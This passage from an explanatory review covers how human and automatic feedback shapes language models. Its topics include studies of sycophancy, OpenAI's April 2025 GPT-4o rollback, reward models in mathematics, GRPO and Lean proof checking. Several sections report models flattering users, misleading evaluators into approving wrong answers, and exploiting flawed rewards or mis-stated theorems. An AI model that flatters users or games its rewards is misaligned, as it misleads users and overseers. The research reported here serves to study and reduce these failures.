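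Wen and colleagues then repeated the training, this time rewarding the model for the true answer or for passing every test in the dataset. Correctness improved, evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approvals increased much less than before. On the reading questions, the model's explanations were unconvincing because it had not been rewarded for explaining well, and many evaluators said they were unsure. On programming, the evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. The same algorithm did far less harm when the reward was accurate, which indicates that the difference between the reward and the truth was to blame.

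The people whose judgements trained the specific reward model had no time limit, so haste doesn't fully explain the result either. But the evaluators who were misled did have a time limit, and experts with several hours might have caught more of the errors. The programming reward came from a poor automatic check, so replacing raters with a program helps only if the program tests enough.

### Do preferences cause sycophancy?

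Many researchers attribute sycophancy to training on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by measuring sycophancy in three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They used three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects. The Perez test measures how often it adopts the user's opinion on politics, philosophy or language research. ELEPHANT measures how often it validates users, avoids direct advice or accepts their framing of a personal problem. The table gives the scores in per cent, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

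| Benchmark | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
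| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase after the supervised stage was in OLMo 3's score on the Perez test, which rose by 11.7 points during the model's last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which does not use human feedback or preference data.

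The 92% figure somewhat understates the effect of preference training. A model with no leaning towards the user would score 50% on the Perez test, so the natural measure is how far a model scores above 50%. By that measure, Tülu 3 had already made 83% of its eventual rise after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then cut its rate of disagreement from 15.2% to 8.0%. The high base scores on SycEval are also hard to interpret, because base models often produce malformed text and may change their answers for reasons other than deference. Still, supervised fine-tuning produced most of the rise on ELEPHANT in all three models, which is hard to reconcile with the view that preference training is the main cause.

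Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Supervised and preference data scored about the same on average, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many supervised examples. The four highest-scoring datasets were all supervised. However, preferred answers scored higher than rejected ones in all three model families, so by this measure preference training pushed weakly towards sycophancy, even where benchmark scores did not rise.

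Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined the human choices directly. They point out that agreement is often appropriate, because users are often right. They used an AI grader, which matched human judgements about 92% of the time, to rate how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claims and whether those claims were valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dataset that Li and colleagues had used to train small models, which became less truthful. Community Alignment contains choices from annotators in five countries.

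| Claims in the conversation | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie. The overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. Chatbot Arena is the worrying exception, since its users strongly preferred answers that endorsed invalid moral claims. These users were judging replies to their own prompts, so the result fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even if raters choose appropriately, a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general when most users in the dataset are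 right. They did not train models on these datasets, so they can't say how often this happens.

The two studies are compatible with the theorem, which gives the conditions under which preferences amplify sycophancy but not how often this happens. They rule out the claim that models become sycophantic only through preference training, but they can't settle what made commercial models sycophantic. Yang and colleagues studied models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and much of the supervised data came from larger commercial models that had learned from preferences. Some of the sycophancy in the supervised stage may therefore have originated in the commercial models' preference training. As a preliminary check, the researchers scored a separate dataset of human preferences and found it less sycophantic than either kind of training data, but this doesn't show what the commercial developers did.

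Commercial models also differ widely. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, 12 of them commercial, and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.18% to 47.88%. Putting a short profile of the user before the question raised the average by about 7 points, without any retraining. Developers can evidently keep sycophancy low, but product features such as user profiles can raise it again.

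### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented case in a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

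Changing how much users' ratings count relative to the main reward can reverse the effect of training on sycophancy, even if the preferences behind both stay the same. As a hypothetical example, suppose the main reward favours correcting a user by 0.5 and the users' ratings favour agreement by 1. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, correction leads by 0.2 and training reduces sycophancy. If they count for 40%, agreement leads by 0.1 and training increases it.

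The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried it and liked it, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter statement on the withdrawal, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said that it will let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

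OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of an update that combined several changes, so it does not isolate the effect of the ratings. It is still evidence that user feedback can shift a commercial model, and that other feedback had previously restrained it.

Users can't easily tell when flattery is misleading them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers with the help of a chatbot. The first set was 2, 4, 6, and the rule was that all the numbers are even. When the chatbot presented random sets of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. With an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, only 5.9% did, about as few as when the researchers told the chatbot to offer only examples that fitted each participant's guess. Such examples make people more confident without giving them reason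 to abandon a wrong guess, and a satisfied user may well give the answer a thumbs-up.

### Better raters and better tools

One remedy is to use raters who know more. Practice helps. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the same pool of raters later reached 82.7% accuracy without assistance, up from 75.1%. But on hard material, even experts don't know enough. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a 2025 project on training reward models, found that people working without AI help labelled answers less accurately than people and language models together, especially on objective questions.

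 Its developers note that annotators may not be experts in every kind of mathematics and programming problem.

Another approach is to give raters a model that looks for mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to critique code. So that they would know where the errors were, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

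The critic also found mistakes in existing training data. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When people re-rated answers rated flawless without seeing critiques, they marked down only 6%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers only answers the critic flagged.

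CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, and included fewer false alarms than CriticGPT did by itself. But McAleese and colleagues warn that critic models may introduce new consistent biases into the labels, and they did not train a model on the improved labels to see whether it made fewer mistakes.

There is evidence that a model's suggestions can sway human raters. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), five people labelled each of a set of quotations, which is a subjective task. All five agreed in 8% of cases when they worked unaided, and in 38% when they saw a language model's suggested labels already highlighted. Their labels also moved closer to the model's. Agreement among raters is normally a sign of reliable labels, but here much of it came from seeing the same suggestions.

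The kind of help that raters get from AI can affect their accuracy. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, more than the human majority did. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Leaving only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the raters could see the search results and quotations that the fact-checker had found, their majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

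Also showing raters the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did not improve their accuracy on these sentences. They did better when the verdict was right, but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Evidence alone helped when the verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Once the raters had more practice, however, evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate. Dividing the work between people and the fact-checker still helped, with an overall accuracy of 90.3%.

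Replacing the raters with a model moves the problem into the model's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge reward a 3-billion-parameter model for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. Another model wrote the scoring guides, some of which called for rewarding answers that validate the user's views. The trained model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the guides favoured the opposite qualities. The researchers had chosen 20 qualities likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen ones produced changes in both directions.

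### Correcting the reward

If the labels remain biased, a developer can adjust the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a user's false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common:

penalty = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative.

As before, m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. The researchers prove that, among all models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base model, this one is closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. In practice, they suggest using a single penalty for all questions, because calculating one for each would take too much computation.

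If the user also believes the misconception in the earlier example, then with the mistaken raters, a penalty of 0.77 keeps the misconception at 70% instead of letting it rise to 92%. But the truth falls from 20% to 13%, because the same raters also prefer "I don't know" to the truth. Correcting the error would take a larger penalty or better labels.

*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) describes a practical version. A small classifier estimates how sycophantic an answer is from the reward model's internal activity, and the developer combines this estimate with the reward. Shapira and colleagues report that this effectively reduced sycophancy when the adjusted reward was used to choose the best of several answers. Nobody has tested whether their own, smaller correction preserves more of the benefits of human feedback. Any such classifier will make mistakes, and training may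 teach the language model to exploit them, for example by endorsing a belief through selective framing instead of open agreement.

The penalty also requires someone to identify which of the users' beliefs are false. If the developer shares a misconception with the raters, nobody will flag it, and the corrected reward will favour it as much as the original did.

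## Which kind of feedback improves mathematical reasoning

In mathematics, a program can check final answers without relying on raters' beliefs. Developers still have to decide whether to also pay people to check every step of the reasoning.

### A verifier that chooses among attempts

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them, but a 6-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 solved 20.6% after learning to write out its steps, and 5.2% when it had to give the answer directly. A single wrong step usually ruined a solution, because the models did not go back to correct it. Extrapolating from the effect of model size, the researchers estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve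 80%.

Their alternative was to let one model write many solutions and have another, the verifier, choose among them. They fine-tuned the first model on written solutions to 7,500 training problems, then had it attempt each problem 100 times. They labelled an attempt correct if its final answer was right, and trained the verifier to predict this label. On a new problem, the first model again wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one it rated most likely to be correct. With enough training problems, this improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

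A verifier of this kind is a reward model trained on outcome feedback, and it needs no human judge once someone has written the answer key. With few training problems, however, the verifier did not help at all, apparently because it memorised the right answers instead of learning what correct reasoning looks like. Small verifiers worked well with large solution-writing models, which led Cobbe and colleagues to suspect that verifiers often rely on coarse cues. Accuracy rose up to about 400 attempts per problem and then fell, because more attempts make it more likely that the verifier will give a wrong solution a high score.

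### Right answers from wrong steps

Labelling solutions by their final answers also rewards invalid reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4. The answer is right but the step is invalid, since the same method wrongly turns 13/36 into 1/6. Outcome feedback gives this solution the same reward as one that divides 16 and 64 by 16, so training does not favour the valid method.

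*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a DeepMind model's answer to a problem about face masks. A man goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly calculated 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and gave the correct answer, 12.

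The team measured how often this happened under different kinds of feedback, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter base model. For outcome feedback, they gave the model five worked examples, had it attempt the training problems, fine-tuned it on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. For process feedback, they fine-tuned the model on written solutions that show every step.

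They also trained two reward models. One learned from final answers, as Cobbe's verifier had. The other also learned from 9,856 step labels, which people produced by marking the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. In the table, faulty reasoning means at least one wrong step in a solution whose final answer is right. Human annotators estimated its frequency from 200 solutions with right final answers per model.

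| Training | Method of choosing among 96 attempts | Wrong answers (%) | Faulty reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced for right answers | Most common answer | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitated written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Reinforced for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitated written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitated written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
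| Reinforced by outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Imitated, then reinforced by outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitated, then reinforced by process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The first two rows have almost the same rate of wrong answers, although a final answer takes only one to four tokens and a full solution takes hundreds. A developer who cares only about answers can therefore avoid most of the labelling. But the model trained on answers reached the right answer by faulty reasoning on about 15% of all problems, compared with 9% for the model that imitated full solutions. Such errors matter in teaching, because students need correct steps and checking the answer will not reveal faulty ones.

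Surprisingly, although the outcome reward model had learned only from final answers, using it to choose among the imitating model's attempts cut faulty reasoning from 11.4% to 4.4%. Its judgements of individual steps agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer itself and compare it with the attempt's answer.

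This works only if wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In the fraction example, 360 proper fractions have the necessary pattern of non-zero digits (the second digit of the numerator matches the first digit of the denominator), and crossing out that digit gives the right value for only four of them. A reward model trained on many such solutions will therefore learn that the step usually fails. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold in other fields. Manipulating users may raise an assistant's satisfaction ratings, for example, in which case a bad process would regularly produce a good outcome.

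The figures for faulty reasoning are imprecise. The 12.4% in the third row would be 2.1% if both annotators had to find a mistake in a solution, and 22.8% if one was enough. The last two rows differ by less than half a percentage point. The data therefore support the large gaps in the table but can't show whether process or outcome reward models are better. On pre-algebra problems from the MATH dataset, the type of feedback made no clear difference either, and every model got between 60% and 70% wrong.

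Reward models also helped decide when not to answer. When the imitating model skipped the 30% of questions that the process reward model scored lowest, its rate of wrong answers fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. The best model in the table solved 87.3% of the problems without skipping any. About a year earlier, Cobbe and colleagues had published an estimate that solving 80% would require more than 100,000 times as many parameters as this model had.

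### Step labels on harder problems

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on competition problems from the MATH dataset, with the base version of GPT-4 and about 80 times as many step labels. People assigned 800,000 labels to steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To have enough training problems, the researchers added 4,500 of the dataset's 5,000 test problems to the training set and tested on the other 500.

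Their process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82. Nine steps at 99% and one at 30% give 0.27, so a single doubtful step can give a solution a low score even when the other steps look good. One drawback is that longer solutions tend to score lower, and thirty steps at 98% each give only 0.55.

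GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and the solution that the process reward model scored highest was right for 78.2% of the problems. An outcome reward model did much worse, and only slightly better than taking the most common answer. The process reward model's lead over both methods grew with the number of solutions. It also led on 234 questions from recent American examinations in mathematics, physics and chemistry, which were published after GPT-4's pretraining data was collected. Choosing among 100 solutions to each question, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for the most common answer.

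This comparison is harder to interpret because the reward models were trained on different solutions, and the outcome labels marked faulty solutions as correct if they reached the right answer. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model replaced the human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions with three kinds of label: a judgement of each step, a judgement of the whole solution, or a check of the final answer.

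Step labels worked best at every dataset size. Judgements of whole solutions also did noticeably better than answer checks, because the large model could reject a right answer reached through bad reasoning. However, the large model had learned from step labels, so the experiment may favour them.

The choice of solutions to label also mattered. The researchers mostly sent labellers solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, so a human label was sure to correct something. In the smaller experiment, a reward model needed about 2.6 times as many randomly chosen solutions to learn as much. Retraining the model that chose the solutions each time new labels came in should have helped further, but it made the process unstable, and the researchers could not find out why.

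Lightman and colleagues showed that step labels produce a reward model that is better at judging finished solutions. They never trained GPT-4 on these rewards, so their results leave open whether such training would improve a model's reasoning.

### Rewards from an answer key

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model that writes the solutions, using an answer key instead of a process reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on written solutions. The company called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

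The model's training data included 26,000 mathematics questions, from school examinations to international olympiads, each with a reference answer. The team left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. A program gave an attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The model could also earn a reward for presenting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Other questions covered programming, science and logic.

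The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares attempts at the same question. For each question the model writes 16 solutions, and each solution gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43 (ignoring the format reward). Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87 and the others have −0.26, so a rare correct answer is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all 16 earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question.

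GRPO then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and caps how much any attempt can influence a single update. It uses the group's average reward for comparison, whereas the older algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished solution. That prediction is difficult when the model may later reverse what it has written.

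It also keeps the usual penalty for departing from a reference model, but Guo and colleagues replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the model's departure from the base model but did not limit how far it could eventually go.

Over 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. Its solutions grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although nobody had shown it how. It solved 95.9% of the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues had used, with a single attempt at each. They had reached 78.2% with the best of 1,860 attempts, but the base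 models also differ, so the feedback can't explain the whole gap. When Guo and colleagues tried the method on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters early in the project, accuracy on AIME did not meaningfully improve.

They had tried process reward models as well, and give three reasons for setting them aside:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a single step.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Models may not label steps well enough, and people can't label enough of them.
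- A model in training learns to exploit a reward model, and retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates the process.

Guo and colleagues list process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts, but they caution that their failure does not prove the approach can't work. They still consider these models good at ranking finished solutions, the task on which Lightman and colleagues tested them.

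The difference in scale helps reconcile the two findings. People labelled 75,000 solutions for Lightman and colleagues, while DeepSeek's programs marked about 70 times as many attempts. Even if each step-by-step label is as useful as several answer checks, the much larger number of checks can outweigh that advantage. Long training also favours solutions that exploit weaknesses in the reward, much as Cobbe's verifier began to fail when it had more than 400 solutions to choose from. A reward model can reward a persuasive but invalid step even when the final answer is wrong, whereas checking against an answer key rewards only solutions with the right final answer.

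By contrast, Uesato and colleagues found that training on a reward model's scores worked better than training on answers directly. They trained for only five rounds, which may have left the model little opportunity to exploit the reward model.

DeepSeek's results weaken the case for paying people to label steps when a problem's answer can be checked. But AIME and MATH scores count only final answers, so they don't measure how many of DeepSeek's correct answers relied on faulty steps. In Uesato's experiments, this kind of error remained when feedback checked only the answer.

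### Checking whole proofs

An answer key doesn't help when the task is to prove a theorem, because the conclusion is known in advance and only the reasoning needs checking. A person or a model can instead grade the proof against a rubric, a list of what a complete proof must establish. A model that grades proofs is a reward model and has the same weaknesses as other reward models. Guo and colleagues found that language models were reliable judges when comparing a short answer with a reference, but were much less suited to judging long or open-ended work.

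Another option is a formal proof. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write theorems and proofs so precisely that a program can check every step. In training, the reward can be 1 if the checker accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so crossing out the sixes in 16/64 would get a reward of 0. Formal checking therefore takes as little effort as outcome feedback but is as strict as process feedback, and no person has to read the proof.

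Several systems now find proofs this way. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how researchers give a problem in ordinary language to AxiomProver, a system from the company Axiom. AxiomProver translates the problem into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies each step. It has sometimes solved an open research problem in about 24 hours without help, after which mathematicians write an explanation for human readers. According to a timeline on Lean's website, Google DeepMind announced in May 2026 that its AlphaProof Nexus had proved results on nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. These accounts don't describe which rewards the developers used in training.

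A proof checker can confirm only the statement it receives. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural-looking Lean version covers all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. If a developer rewarded a model for either proving or disproving this version, the model could earn the full reward with one line of arithmetic, without learning anything about Fermat's theorem.

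### Research mathematics in late 2026

Language models now prove new theorems in large numbers, five years after they struggled with GSM8K. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had attempted. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The results cover 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by one AI-generated list. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which are often easier to find by search than a general proof.

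About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error, and according to Xena, none of them had Lean code. Formal checks catch this kind of error. Leech and colleagues count another 14 proofs that needed repairs, but they consider such repairs normal in research mathematics.

Formal proofs have grown too. Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Xena's author could check only after borrowing a machine with 96 processor cores. Axiom's system has proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Seven specialists in formal proof, including Avigad and Buzzard, write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally".

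These results show that current models can reason at the level of research mathematics, but they are weak evidence about which feedback made this possible. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company's announcement of the October release, states that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. The announcement does not describe how OpenAI trained the model, so one can't credit the results to answer keys, step labels or proof checking. *DeepSeek-R1* is more informative about training, although the model it describes is much weaker.

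### What people still supply

Automatic checks have replaced much of the human judging, but they depend on material that people prepare. People wrote the problems and solutions in GSM8K, and Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contained a serious error. DeepSeek's team needed 26,000 questions with reference answers. They also had people rewrite some of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style, to make the final version of DeepSeek-R1 easier to read. The team used these examples to guide the rewriting of many more.

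A mistake in this material is a systematic error because the program repeats it on every attempt. Suppose an answer key gives 7 where the correct answer is 8, and 15 of 16 attempts reach 8. The program marks all 15 as wrong. If the remaining attempt makes an error and reaches 7, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87, the largest possible in a group of 16. Similarly, if a rubric omits a necessary case, every proof with that gap will get full marks.

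Formal statements need the most specialised work. Lean users rely on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that human experts have checked, but it does not yet cover much of research mathematics. At the time of Xena's post, one attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The statement of Axiom's classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of those that define the exceptional groups.

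The author considers the proof by Axiom's system the strongest evidence that the classification statement is correct. A proof rules out definitions that would make the statement false, but the statement could still be weaker than the intended theorem.

Among OpenAI's October results, Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more, and the mismatch does not make the paper wrong, but someone had to read both the paper and the code to notice it.

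Avigad and colleagues support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but are deeply concerned by calls to do it as fast as possible, because they expect such haste would do lasting damage. A wrong definition in a shared library would be especially harmful for training. Every theorem that uses the definition would inherit the error, and the checker would keep rewarding models for proving something other than what mathematicians meant.

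## Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability or select what was already there?

If reinforcement learning only selects among answers the base model could already give, it can make the model reliable on problems it sometimes solves, but it can't correct an error if the right reasoning never appears. Selection is usually enough to correct a popular misconception, but a model may fail every attempt at a hard mathematics problem, leaving no correct answer to select.

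### Counting successes over many attempts

A model whose accuracy on a problem rises from 5% to 80% after reinforcement learning may have learned a new method, or it may be using an old one more often. Single-attempt accuracy can't distinguish the two, so researchers check whether the base model can solve the problem given more attempts. They measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@64 of about 96% on that problem, because the chance that all 64 attempts fail is 0.95^64, or about 4%.

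Sampling exactly k answers per problem gives a noisy estimate. Researchers usually sample a larger number, n, count the c correct answers, and calculate for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so pass@2 is 0.5. The average over all problems is the model's score. When k equals n there is only one possible choice, so a single correct answer decides whether the problem counts as solved.

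That means luck can inflate scores at large values of k. Answers on the AIME, the competition on which DeepSeek tested its model, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guesses would include the right answer at least once about 23% of the time with 256 attempts, and about 64% with 1,024. The model whose answers vary more, usually the base model, also benefits more from luck.

### The case for selection

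Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up when given tens or hundreds of attempts, and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per question.

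The table follows a 7-billion-parameter model that the team trained with GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm, on 2,000 competition problems. The figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
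| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training nearly tripled first-attempt accuracy on new problems but did not increase the number the model could solve in 256 attempts. That number fell, but the evidence that training reduced the range of problems the model could solve is weaker than the evidence that it failed to expand it. Most of the decline came after step 150, when accuracy was still rising quickly on the training problems but hardly at all on new ones, so the model may have been overfitting to a small training set. Models trained with three of the six algorithms the team compared also solved slightly more new problems than the base model in 256 attempts.

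Results on individual problems fit the same account. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Among 51 programming problems, the trained model solved only one that its starting model had missed. The programming solutions are very unlikely to be lucky guesses, because they passed every unit test. To check for guessing in mathematics, the researchers read the solutions to problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K and, after removing questions that were easy to guess, for 5 of 6 on the AIME.

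Fine-tuning on another model's solutions had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k. A network of that size can evidently reason better than reinforcement learning had made it, but it needs examples to learn from.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, explain why examples matter so much. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. They prove that when the reward is simply right or wrong, the objective of several popular algorithms is to raise the average of h(p) over the questions, where h is an increasing function that depends on the algorithm. For REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm, h(p) is p. For rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on its correct attempts, h(p) is close to log p, and for GRPO it is close to 2 arcsin √p.

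By the chain rule, the update for a question is h′(p) times the gradient of p, so the choice of h determines how much weight rare successes get. REINFORCE gives a question that the model gets right 1% of the time the same weight as one it gets right half the time. GRPO gives it about 5 times the weight, and rejection sampling gives it 50 times. But each algorithm has to estimate the gradient from sampled attempts. Davis and Recht conclude that no version of these algorithms can make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

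Their argument limits where training can start, but not how well the model can eventually perform. Each of these objectives reaches its maximum only when the model answers every question correctly, regardless of how the base model performed. The model also changes during training, so it may begin to solve a question it failed at the start.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but that the trained model got right. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29. However, these problems were not far beyond the base model, since its random samples were right 23.5% of the time. Problems that the base model fails hundreds of times would make a stronger test.

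In another model of the same size, Du and colleagues found that short training mostly taught the answer format the grader expected. The share of answers that were correct and properly formatted rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share correct in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. In one example, the model worked out that the answer was 7 both before and after training, but put it between the required markers only after training.

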